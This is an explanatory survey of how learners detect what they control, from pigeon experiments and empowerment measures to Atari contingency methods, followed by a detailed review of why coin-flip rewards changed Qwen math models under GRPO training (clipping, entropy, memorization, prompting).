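A pigeon that repeats a useless ritual may still be able to tell what it controls. Inside Science, a science news service, reports that the psychologist Peter Killeen had pigeons indicate whether an event was due to their own action or happened at random. The birds did as well as people on the same task. Acting without control could therefore be a reasonable strategy, rather than a failure to detect the lack of control, if missing a real opportunity is worse than wasting effort.

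Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, made an evolutionary version of this argument. They modelled when natural selection favours treating one event as the cause of another, and derived an inequality that gives the condition. A simple case shows how such a condition works. Suppose an animal can't tell levers apart, each press costs .1, and a reward is worth 1. A share q of levers work like Lever 1, with a ΔP of .8, and the rest have a ΔP of zero. Pressing pays on average when

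q × .8 > .1

so it is worthwhile if more than one lever in eight works. If one in five does, an animal that presses every lever gains .06 per press on average, even though 80% of its presses go to levers that do nothing. Evolution would favour it over an animal that never pressed. If the cost of a press rises to .2, the break-even share becomes one in four, and pressing every lever becomes a losing policy.

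The Bayesian version is about how a learner corrects its beliefs. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* points out that people find out what an action does only if they take it, and therefore treats their initial belief about control as especially important. Someone who wrongly believes that a lever is useless may never press it and so never discover the mistake, while someone who wrongly believes that it works will press it and collect evidence. Yon and colleagues mention Bayesian models in which pessimists about control miss rewards, while people with inflated beliefs don't suffer. The claim about inflated beliefs can hold only where useless actions have little downside.

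In *Psychiatry*, a paper on decision-making in depression, Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan show how a belief in control encourages exploration. In their example, a slot machine has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. An untried machine could pay anything from 1 to 5, so its expected payoff is 3. With one pull left, the familiar machine is the better choice. With two pulls left, the new machine is better for a player who is certain that it will keep repeating its first payoff. The first pull yields 3 on average. The player then stays if it paid 4 or 5 and otherwise goes back to the familiar machine, so the second pull yields 3.72 on average. The total is 6.72, compared with 6.4 for staying with the familiar machine. A player who thinks a machine's past payoffs don't help predict its next one has no such reason to explore.

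Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy volunteers and 15 people with major depression, who chose among slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. Payoffs were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable afterwards. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they believed they had less control, and the link was much stronger once payoffs became reliable. This fits the idea that pessimism can outlast the conditions that justified it, though the study measured hopelessness and did not induce it. The model defines control as getting the same outcome each time an action is repeated, which differs from contingency. Two levers that both always turn on a light would count as highly controllable, although choosing between them makes no difference. The researchers acknowledge this and chose the definition to keep the mathematics manageable.

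*Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* applies the argument about the consequences of errors to situations where control comes and goes. In that study, a bias towards assuming control helped people recognize when they had regained it, but gave them an illusion of control when they hadn't. The researchers suspect that the bias might be justified, because failing to notice real control hurt both the person and a partner, while misplaced effort hurt only the person who made it.

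These arguments justify acting under uncertainty, but they don't show that the false belief itself is useful. In the lever example, an animal that could tell working levers from useless ones would press only the working ones and gain .14 per lever on average, compared with .06 for pressing every lever. Knowing which levers work would therefore be worth .08 per lever.

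## The view that control has to be tested by intervening

An animal can find out which levers work by testing them. Take the same mixture of levers as before: a press costs .1, a reward is worth 1, one lever in five works like Lever 1, and the rest are like Lever 2. Suppose the animal meets each lever on 100 occasions. It presses on 10 of the first 20, which it picks at random, and then keeps pressing only if the light came on at least five more times with a press than without. This rule misjudges about 1% of levers of either kind. Compared with never pressing, the animal gains about 11.6 per lever on average. Pressing every time gains 6, and knowing from the start which levers work would gain 14. (Testing pays only if the lever stays in use for a while. With fewer than about 28 occasions, pressing every time does better.)

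On this view, a trained system needs something like that test because reward alone is a poor way to detect control. A learner whose updates cancel out keeps no record that its actions made no difference, and one that has drifted into a habit stops trying the alternatives that would show whether the habit matters. Reward can also be too rare to learn from. A system can instead estimate its influence directly, by working out how the next state of the world depends on its action. Researchers have built such estimators mainly for video games and simulated robots.

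### Finding the controllable part of a picture

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, looked for control in the screen image instead of the score. They defined the contingent region at a given moment as the set of pixels whose next colour depends on the player's action. In Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a busy road, the region covers the chicken but not the cars.

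An Atari emulator can save and reload a game, so the researchers could return to the same moment, try different joystick actions and mark the pixels that differed. They trained a classifier on these examples to predict the controllable pixels from the current and previous frames. Its average precision, the share of flagged pixels that were controllable, was .40. Its recall, the share of controllable pixels that it flagged, was .57. Both figures are low partly because the classifier labelled pixels in blocks of 25. It still located the player's character in every game that had one.

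Few environments outside an emulator can be reset to the same moment, so a second version learned from experience how likely each pixel was to change colour after each action. It flagged a pixel when the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. Precision fell to .22 and recall to .36. One difficulty was choosing the threshold, since the best value was .1 for Space Invaders and 10 for Beam Rider.

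Bellemare and colleagues gave the character's estimated position to an agent that learned from the score. On 46 games that they hadn't used for design, the emulator-trained classifier's estimates significantly improved results in 17 and worsened them in 7. With a different set of visual features, the figures were 22 and 6. So an agent that learns from reward often does better when it knows what it controls, though here the researchers supplied that knowledge.

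### Guessing the action from its effect

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found the controllable region without reloading games or labelling examples. They trained a network to predict from two consecutive pictures which action the agent had taken in between. The network divides the picture into a grid and gives each cell a weight. Only cells that help predict the action should end up with high weights, and these tend to contain the player's character.

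They used the character's position to encourage exploration. The agent received a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a position, or 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, a standard agent reached an average score of 13 in 100 million steps. The bonus raised this to 6,635, while a similar bonus based on the whole screen image reached 412.

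Guessing the action is an indirect test of control, and Choi and colleagues note two problems with it. When an action has no effect, such as in the middle of a jump, the screen doesn't show which action the agent took. An agent may also come to favour a few actions heavily, and a network can then guess well without using the screen image.

A shared cause can also fool the network. In the earlier example of the disconnected lever, the light runs on a timer. If a network that sees the light but not the time of day guesses "press" when the light is on and "no press" when it is off, it will be right 82% of the time, compared with 50% without the light, so the light looks controllable even though the lever does nothing.

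The method can also miss real effects. *Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) gives the example of an agent that pushes a box by moving right. The network can identify the action from the agent's own change of position, so it doesn't need information about the box.

### Comparing with what other actions would have done

Corcoll and colleagues' alternative, the Controlled Effect Network, compares what happened with what would normally have happened:

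controlled effect of an action = the change that followed it − the average change over all available actions

Suppose an agent has five actions and only moving left pushes a box, by one square. The average change is .2 squares, so moving left has a controlled effect of .8 and each other action has one of −.2. Ignoring small values leaves only the push. They point out that this is the same subtraction as in the advantage, with reward replaced by change in the world. If a fair coin flip decides whether to press Lever 1, the light comes on half the time on average. Pressing then has a controlled effect of .9 − .5 = .4 and not pressing has one of −.4, and the difference between the two is ΔP.

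An agent never sees what its other actions would have done, so the network has to learn the average change across actions. One branch receives only the current picture and predicts as much of the coming change as it can. Because training penalizes squared errors, its best prediction is that average. A second branch also receives the action and predicts what remains.

Corcoll and colleagues gave a simple classifier the parts of the picture that each method marked as controlled, and tested whether it could tell how objects had moved. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. For boxes that the agent pushed, the Controlled Effect Network scored .78, though its score varied widely between runs, and Choi and colleagues' method scored .32. For lights that the agent switched on from a distance, the scores were .93 and .41. But when the classifier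 read a network's internal representation instead, a simpler action-guessing network scored .99 on the lights, almost the same as the Controlled Effect Network's 1.0.

The average has to come from varied behaviour, ideally random actions, because an action the agent almost always takes dominates the average and so appears to have little effect. If an agent moves left 95% of the time when it is next to the box, the average change there is .95 squares, and moving left gets a controlled effect of only .05.

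Unlike Corcoll and colleagues, who credit individual actions, Seitzer and colleagues credit the agent's situation, using a measure calculated from a network's predictions for several random actions. On the pick-and-place task, their measure scored .97, compared with .79 for simply checking for contact between objects and .46, no better than chance, for an earlier method that used a network's attention weights. The approach requires researchers to divide the world into objects beforehand and assumes that the recorded state includes every shared cause.

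### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a broader measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about a later state:

empowerment in state s = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(S′; A | S = s)

Seitzer and colleagues' measure assumes that actions are chosen uniformly at random, so for a single step it can't exceed empowerment. For the two levers, both measures give the same values, .53 bits and 0. Empowerment measures the control available to an agent, whatever its habits. Someone who always presses Lever 1 transmits no information through it, because their action never varies, but their empowerment is still .53 bits.

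*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a light switch and a dimmer dial. A dial with eight brightness levels gives 3 bits of empowerment (2³ = 8), compared with 1 bit for the switch. A dial that picks a level at random with each turn gives 0 bits, even though its outcomes vary just as much.

Empowerment can also cover several actions in a row. A button that toggles a lamp gives 1 bit however many times the agent may press it, because the lamp can only end up on or off. An agent that takes three steps along a corridor, each left or right, can end up in four places, which gives 2 bits. Empowerment is a single number for the whole state, so it doesn't identify which parts of the world the agent controls. It is also hard to calculate when the state is a picture.

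### A screen of random static

Many exploration methods reward an agent for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. This works badly if the world contains something permanently unpredictable, a difficulty known as the noisy-TV problem.

Suppose a screen has 100 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random in every frame. A bonus equal to the surprise of each frame pays 100 bits every time, forever, because no amount of experience makes static predictable. A bonus for novelty has the same weakness, since the screen has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures and practically never repeats one. (A bonus for improving predictions would fade, because predictions of static don't improve.)

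One measure of control takes the unpredictability of the outcome and subtracts the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. Seitzer and colleagues give this as an equivalent form of their measure. The table assumes that the agent chooses between two actions by coin flip.

| | Unpredictability before the action is known | Unpredictability after | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static that the agent can't affect | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |
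| Lamp with a working switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Static that the agent can turn on or off | 51 bits | 50 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that gets a bonus for surprise and has a button to turn the static on or off would leave it on. The button scores exactly the same as the lamp switch on the control measure.

Song, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Mega-Reward* (2019) with random noise in six Atari games. They gave an agent a bonus for novelty, then excluded from the novelty calculation whatever the agent didn't seem to control. In Montezuma's Revenge with moderate noise, this raised the score from 313 to 7,934. Using Choi and colleagues' method to decide what to exclude gave 7,138. Scores also improved greatly in two of the other games, but not in Pitfall. The agent can move the camera there, so every part of the picture seems to be under its control. With more noise, excluding the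 uncontrolled parts no longer protected the agent from the noise in Montezuma's Revenge.

Song and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for gaining control, including indirect control, such as destroying an enemy with a bullet they fired. This scored higher than a reward based on empowerment in 14 of 18 games. It failed in games that end with a flashing screen, because dying appeared to give the agent control over the entire picture. In a sense the agent did control the flash, since it could choose whether to die. Real control can be worthless or harmful, so an agent that detects it still needs some other reason to use it.

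### Randomizing the actions

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, addressed the problem of shared causes by making the agent act at random. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, is for an agent that receives a long list of numerical readings, of which only some respond to its actions. The method sorts the readings before the agent starts learning its task:

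1. Collect 80 runs of 200 steps in which the agent moves its joints in smooth waves, with slight adjustments to its state. Collect another 80 in which every action is uniformly random.
2. For each reading in each run, calculate the average size of its change over 1 step, 5 steps and 10 steps. The longer gaps allow for delayed effects.
3. For each gap, compare the 80 averages from the wave runs with the 80 from the random runs using Welch's t-test. This divides the difference in means by √(v₁/80 + v₂/80), where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two sets, which needn't be equal.
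4. Multiply the smallest of the reading's three p-values by three, to allow for having run three tests.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the selected readings to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than .05 × rank / number of readings. The agent keeps every reading up to that point and discards the rest.

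The correction matters because there are so many tests. With 50 irrelevant readings and an uncorrected cut-off of .05, two or three would pass by chance. If there are also 17 relevant readings and they have the lowest p-values, the best irrelevant reading would need a p-value below .05 × 18/67, or about .013, to pass.

The lever example shows why the method measures how often an outcome changes rather than how often it occurs. Suppose a light is on exactly when someone holds down a lever, and the person habitually holds it for ten checks and then releases it for ten. The light is on half the time and changes at 10% of checks. If a coin flip decides at each check whether the person holds the lever, the light is still on half the time but changes at 50% of checks. A light on a timer would behave the same in both cases, even if the person's habit happened to match the timer.

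Liu and colleagues took six simulated robot tasks and added 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant readings, for 12 settings in all. The robot's actions did not affect any of the added readings. Some fluctuated independently. In the larger sets, others matched the robot's real readings in scale, variance and persistence over time, and a few drifted upwards during a run, as rewards typically do.

Precision and recall both averaged .95. In a task where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, the robot had 6 real readings and 50 irrelevant ones. An agent that received all 56 scored 12, while one that received only the readings selected by the test scored 929. An agent given exactly the right readings scored 925. When readings were chosen by how well they helped to guess the action, two of the six chosen were irrelevant, and the agent scored 28.

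Liu and colleagues report that their method did as well as agents given exactly the right readings in 11 of the 12 settings. The match on a hopping task is uninformative because every agent scored close to zero. Selection wasn't always necessary. A walking robot with 24 real readings and 50 irrelevant ones scored 902 using all of them and 792 after selection.

A further experiment added a shared cause, a hidden process that influenced both the robot's actions and 12 irrelevant readings. Choosing the readings most strongly associated with the actions had an F1 of .92 without the hidden process and .40 with it. Guessing the action fell from .87 to .73. The randomized test scored .93 without the hidden process and .95 with it.

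The method could also detect weak control. Liu and colleagues built readings by adding a part that depended on the action, with weight α, to an independent part, with weight 1 − α. The test correctly selected none of these readings at α = 0 and selected all of them by about α = .05 on both tasks. Precision never fell below .92. They describe α = .05 as about 5% of the variance. If the two parts vary equally and independently, though, the controlled share is only about .3% (.05²/(.05² + .95²)), so the test would be detecting weaker control than they describe.

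The test can miss controllable readings because it detects one only if the two kinds of behaviour make that reading change by different amounts. Liu and colleagues constructed readings whose average level responded to the action but whose step-by-step changes didn't, and the standard version missed nearly all of them. Adding a test of average levels caught every one, with little loss of precision. Recall was also only .75 on the hopping task, where some real readings responded weakly. With 100 irrelevant readings on the reaching task, precision was .86, meaning the test selected about one irrelevant reading along with the six real ones.

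Intervening also means overriding the agent's actions, which is easy in simulation but could be dangerous with a physical robot. What the actions influence has to stay the same during testing, and a single selection for the whole task can't show that control comes and goes, as it does for Seitzer and colleagues' robot arm.

Liu and colleagues tested observations, not rewards. The same comparison could in principle reveal that a reward is random, but uniformly random actions wouldn't suit a language model. A checker would almost never accept random tokens, because they make nonsense, so the comparison would need a source of coherent answers, both correct and wrong.

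### Children and adults choosing between machines

People seem to run tests of this kind from an early age. Yiu and colleagues describe studies in which researchers tied a baby's foot to a mobile so that kicking moved it. The infants alternated between kicking and keeping still, so the mobile moved less than it could have, but they could see what it did without a kick.

In their own first experiment, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines change the sizes of stars. One machine always produced the same size, whichever slot the star went into. Another matched the size to the slot, and the third produced sizes at random. When asked to make an extra-small star, which none of the machines had yet produced, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the extra-small slot on the matching machine, while 20% of children and 5% of adults chose the random machine.

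The machine with a single output is predictable but gives no control, like two levers that both always turn on a light, although Yiu and colleagues call it purely controllable. Its empowerment is 0 bits, the same as the random machine's, while the matching machine's three slots give 1.58 bits. People's choice of the matching machine therefore shows that they distinguish control from both predictability and variety.

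A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines that each combined control and randomness. One let people control size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Participants tried the slots themselves. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of children and 63% of adults picked the right slot out of eight.

These results are good evidence that people can tell controllable features from random ones, but weaker evidence that people value control for its own sake, because the matching machine was also the best way to complete the tasks. When Yiu and colleagues asked which machine participants would keep to play with, 59% of adults still chose the matching one, but children's choices were spread almost evenly across all three machines.

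### What each view predicts

A learner that samples its actions is already experimenting, even without a separate test. The views therefore differ more over what happens when it stops varying its actions and whether it retains any estimate of its influence on outcomes. The predictions below are inferences from the arguments for each view, and few researchers have stated them in this form.

| | Learning from reward detects control | Reward strengthens whatever came before it | Control has to be tested by intervening |
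|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | No average change in behaviour, apart from effects of other parts of the training method | Each copy settles into a habit, usually one it already favoured, and copies grow apart | Behaviour may change, but the learner doesn't register its lack of control without a direct comparison |
| Noisy reward | Slower learning in the right direction while ΔP stays above zero | More copies settle on wrong answers as ΔP falls | Weak control is detectable, but halving ΔP requires about four times as many varied trials |
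| Hypothesis complexity | No general pull towards complicated rules, because none earns more than another under random reward | Coincidences can build up into elaborate rules | Elaborate rules survive until the learner varies their parts separately |
| Recorded data | The learner finds real contingencies if the data cover enough actions and situations | The learner copies whatever preceded success, including luck | Control and shared causes look alike unless the recorded actions were randomized or the causes are in the data |
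| Judgements in context | Accurate if training included enough tasks that depended on judging control | Too high when actions and good outcomes are both frequent | More accurate when the model can choose its own tests than when it only reads evidence |
| Later learning | Past control helps only through what the learner learned from it | Habits from random reward get in the way of new learning | Past control helps if it taught the learner to explore and compare |

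## Whether completely random rewards change a language model

Random rewards can change a language model considerably. In the best-known experiment, training with rewards assigned by coin flip greatly improved a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark, but the same training helped most other models little. Researchers disagree about the cause, and none of their experiments shows that a model detected that the rewards were random.

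### One round of training, step by step

Most of these experiments use RLVR with GRPO but replace the checker with a coin flip. If four answers to a question get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both .5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely and those of the other two less likely.

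The training program spreads a large batch of answers over several updates. By the later updates, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so clipping limits how far each token's probability can move.

For clipping, GRPO divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it. With A for the advantage, each token contributes

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

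where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is often .2. If the advantage is positive, the token gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. If the advantage is negative, the push stops once the probability has fallen by 20%. A token above the upper limit can still be pushed down, and one below the lower limit can still be pushed up.

Shao and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 64 questions and split the 1,024 answers across eight updates. Clipping can affect only the last seven updates of a batch, because every ratio is 1 in the first.

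Random rewards also change the model on questions it has already mastered. When an accurate checker accepts all 16 answers to a question, that question doesn't change the model. If coin flips decide the rewards, all 16 match only about once in 33,000 groups, so nearly every question keeps changing the model.

### What coin flips did to Qwen

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. After 300 training steps, coin-flip rewards had raised its accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The gain from coin flips came more slowly, and a smaller model from the same series improved only after about 100 steps.

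Llama and OLMo models improved little under random reward, and some got worse. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every kind of reward that Shao and colleagues tried except random reward. The large gain from random reward therefore occurred mainly in Qwen's mathematics models.

The gain in accuracy hardly depended on how often the rewards came. Reward probabilities of .7, .5, .3 and .001 all eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing. At .001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a reward, so about one question in a batch of 64 affects the model. The rewarded answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 get −.26 each. AdamW, the usual optimizer for GRPO, scales its steps to the size of recent gradients, which may be why such rare rewards still changed the model so much.

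The most visible change was that the model wrote code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it and wrote down what the output might be. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28%. Under random reward, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, to about 59%. So writing more code could explain about half of the improvement.

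Shao and colleagues also showed that code helps this model without any training. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points but lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Llama and the base OLMo model never wrote code on their own, and a fine-tuned OLMo model wrote it 98% of the time but did worse with it. These differences explain why strengthening existing habits would help Qwen and not the others, but they don't explain why random reward strengthens a habit.

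The gain was smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), random reward raised accuracy by 10.2 points, and true reward raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which was written after the models came out, rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about 2 points may not be meaningful.

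### Why drift alone is not enough

Random rewards push a learner in no particular direction on average, though any single copy drifts. To see why drift can't produce a repeatable gain by itself, imagine a policy stored as a table, with a separate probability of answering each of 500 questions correctly. Suppose each probability starts at .494 and follows the reward-inaction rule until the model always gets that question right or always gets it wrong. About 49.4% of the questions end up always right, so the expected score is the same as before. Its standard deviation is √(.494 × .506/500), or about 2.2 points. A gain of 21.4 points would be more than nine standard deviations away. (A softmax policy with two possible answers adds a slight pull towards .5, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones.)

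Unlike a table, a language model uses the same weights to answer every question, so a habit such as writing code can drift in the same direction across all questions at once. If every copy of the Qwen model ended up either always or never writing code, about 65% of copies would finish at 60.9% accuracy and 35% at 28%. The average would still be 49.4%, but a researcher who trained four copies would have an 18% chance of seeing all four improve. A few successful runs are therefore weak evidence of a systematic effect.

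Average accuracy can rise only if something biases the drift in one direction, or if equal changes in opposite directions affect accuracy by different amounts. The second is impossible in the table but possible in a neural network, where one random change might bring out an ability while the opposite change does little harm.

### How clipping favours likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping causes the bias. They left the exact mechanism to future work in their first version, from June 2025, but gave clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

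The limits are the same in percentage terms for every token, but they leave likely tokens more room to change. The table uses ε = .2, and its last two columns give the distance to each limit in θ, the number that sets the probability in the softmax learner described earlier.

| Probability when sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit | Distance down in θ | Distance up in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | .64 | .96 | .81 | 1.79 |
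| .05 | .04 | .06 | .23 | .19 |

The likely token can gain .16 in probability before it reaches its upper limit, while the unlikely one can gain only .01. A token that starts above .83 can't reach its upper limit, because that limit is greater than 1.

If earlier updates in a batch have raised the unlikely token's probability above .06, clipping blocks further increases when the token appears in a rewarded answer but still allows decreases when it appears in an unrewarded one. Since the rewards are random, the probability falls on average. Below .04 the opposite happens, and the probability rises. Clipping therefore pulls tokens that pass either limit back towards their old probabilities. The unlikely token reaches its upper limit sooner, so clipping pulls it down more often than up, while the likely token reaches its lower limit sooner and is pulled up more often. Over many batches, the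 model should produce the tokens it already favoured even more often.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed about level without it. Accuracy and the use of code also rose with clipping, while three ways of removing it produced no reliable improvement. But two of those ways made only one update per batch instead of eight, so the models might have changed too little. The third removed clipping from the training code and kept all eight updates, but its results varied enormously between runs, and some runs reached high accuracy.

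In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training questions and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The upper limit applied to at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated from their theory that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. They concluded that clipping provides no useful learning signal.

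The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than the failed replication, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. The unclipped part is random, so its total effect grows with the square root of the number of updates. An effect that always has the same direction grows in proportion to the number of updates, so even if it were a seventeenth as large, it would catch up after 17², or about 290, updates. Shao and colleagues trained for up to 2,400 updates (300 steps of up to eight each). The small size of clipping's effect therefore doesn't rule it out as the cause, though nobody has shown that its direction is that consistent.

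A model can apparently improve under random reward even without clipping. In one run without it, the accuracy of a Llama model that had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply, a kind of failure that clipping helps prevent.

### What the two limits do to entropy

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how each limit affects it. They analysed a simplified policy that stores separate numbers for every possible text so far. With random reward and no clipping, the expected change in entropy is zero if the learning steps are small enough to ignore squared terms. With clipping, in one of the two versions they analysed,

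change in entropy ∝ f_low × (S_low − H) − f_high × (S_high − H)

H is the entropy at that point in the text, and f_low and f_high are the shares of probability on tokens beyond the lower and upper limits. S_low and S_high are the average surprisals of those tokens, where a token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability.

Suppose one token has a probability of .8 of coming next and four others have a probability of .05 each. The entropy is 1.12 bits, and the surprisal is .32 bits for the likely token and 4.32 bits for each unlikely one. If the tokens beyond the limits are unlikely ones, both brackets equal 3.2 bits. The lower limit then raises entropy by stopping unlikely tokens from becoming even rarer, and the upper limit lowers entropy by stopping them from becoming more common. If the clipped tokens were the likely ones, both effects would reverse. Park and colleagues argue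 that the clipped tokens are mostly unlikely ones because pretrained models put most of their probability on a few tokens at each step.

When clipping uses the same ε in both directions, an unlikely token's probability has less room to rise before it reaches its upper limit, so we would expect entropy to fall overall. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. They attribute the rise to squared terms that the simpler analysis leaves out. For a choice between two actions, they calculate that random reward without clipping lowers entropy if the more likely action has a probability below about 0.82 and raises it above that. Language models often give one token a very high probability, so a rise is plausible.

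Lower entropy can improve a model's accuracy even if the model learns nothing. Suppose a model answers 300 questions correctly 70% of the time and another 200 correctly 20% of the time, and whenever it misses a given question it gives the same wrong answer. Its expected score is 50%. If it always gave its most common answer to each question, it would get the 300 right and the 200 wrong, for a score of 60%. Unbiased drift would leave the expected score at 50%, so it wouldn't produce the gain that a consistent fall in entropy can.

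Park and colleagues think falling entropy consistently drives the effects of random reward. Chen and colleagues disagree, because their models also improved while entropy was rising. In another of their experiments, a model settled on a worse policy as its entropy fell. Falling entropy may therefore explain some gains if the model's most likely answers are right, but it can't explain all of them.

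Findings about entropy also depend on the training software. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case where fixing numerical precision made entropy rise rapidly under a training method that had previously made it collapse. The paper suggests that some reported collapses may have been artefacts of precision errors. Adjusting the limits doesn't fully stabilize training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a higher upper limit delayed the collapse of entropy but did not prevent it. According to *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), a stricter lower limit removed extreme updates, but training still collapsed. All three papers are about ordinary training, in which the rewards carried information.

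### Whether the model remembered the test

If Qwen saw the MATH-500 questions during its original training, random reward may have made it recall their answers more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this explanation. In its test, models received the first 60% of each problem's text and had to complete the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The weak results on AIME 2025 also fit this explanation.

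Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside the model. They copied internal activations from a trained Qwen model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how often the original gave the right answer. This worked well up to layers 18 to 20 and then abruptly failed, which they interpret as the point where the model retrieves the answer. The same procedure had little effect in Llama. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in Qwen raised or lowered its performance on the questions it had probably seen.

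Some of this evidence is circular. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but better reasoning would also produce that change. They also found that answers became more predictable to the model while the full text became less so, a pattern they associate with memorization. They measured this in models rewarded for wrong answers, so it may not hold for random rewards. On the clean benchmark LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to format or organize its answers better.

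Memorization can't explain every gain. Mao and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-2 with random reward and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model could not have memorized. Scores still rose by more than 40 points in some runs. Yan and colleagues also found no sign that OLMo-2 had memorized the benchmarks. Even for Qwen, memorization would explain which ability random reward brought out, but not what pushed the model towards using it.

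### Whether better answers to the test prompt explain it

A model's score also depends on how researchers ask the questions and extract the answers. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues (2025) attributed the apparent gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random reward did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

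Shao and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible for part of the gain. Asking for Python was enough to raise Qwen's accuracy by 15 points, and irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt sometimes raised it significantly. Rewarding answers only for avoiding excessive repetition also helped. The original score of 49.4% therefore understated what the model could do with a better prompt, and training may have had an effect similar to improving the prompt.

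It's less clear that this is an artefact. A model that has learned to answer more effectively does give more correct answers, even if its knowledge is the same. But comparing a trained model with an untrained one that was given a poor prompt exaggerates how much the training achieved. A fairer comparison would use the best prompt for each.

### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues propose that random reward helps strong models because it does less damage to them. Suppose a model gives 16 answers, of which 8 are correct. If a checker scores them accurately, the correct answers' rewards exceed the group mean by a total of 8 × (1 − .5) = 4. If coin flips set the rewards instead, that total averages zero, so the expected loss is 4. If 14 of the answers are correct, the expected loss is only 14 × (1 − .875) = 1.75.

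The calculation explains why accuracy fluctuates most in models that get about half of their answers right, but not why a model would improve. Under random reward, the expected push towards correct answers is zero, however strong the model is. The loss is smaller for the stronger model only because it would have learned less from a sound checker. The formula also gives the same expected loss of 1.75 when 2 of the 16 answers are correct, although Chen and colleagues show that the mix of errors differs.

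Their experiments support the role of model strength more directly. After training on hard AIME questions with random reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models improved steadily at first. One was the Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs. They also cite this model as evidence against memorization, but it is a poor test of that explanation because, as they note, both its base model and its teacher model showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

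In a sharper test, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each source of answers. One version came from the end of the model's general training, and the other had a little more training on a mixture that included more task-focused data.

| Model that wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
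|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers, so the gains must depend on something about the model being trained, not only on the quality of the answers. In one run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80% after training on answers written by the weaker one.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. There were 32 runs of each kind. Neither kind of prompt contained a real question, so the model couldn't have learned or recalled any answers. Mao and colleagues suggest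 that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to strengthen.

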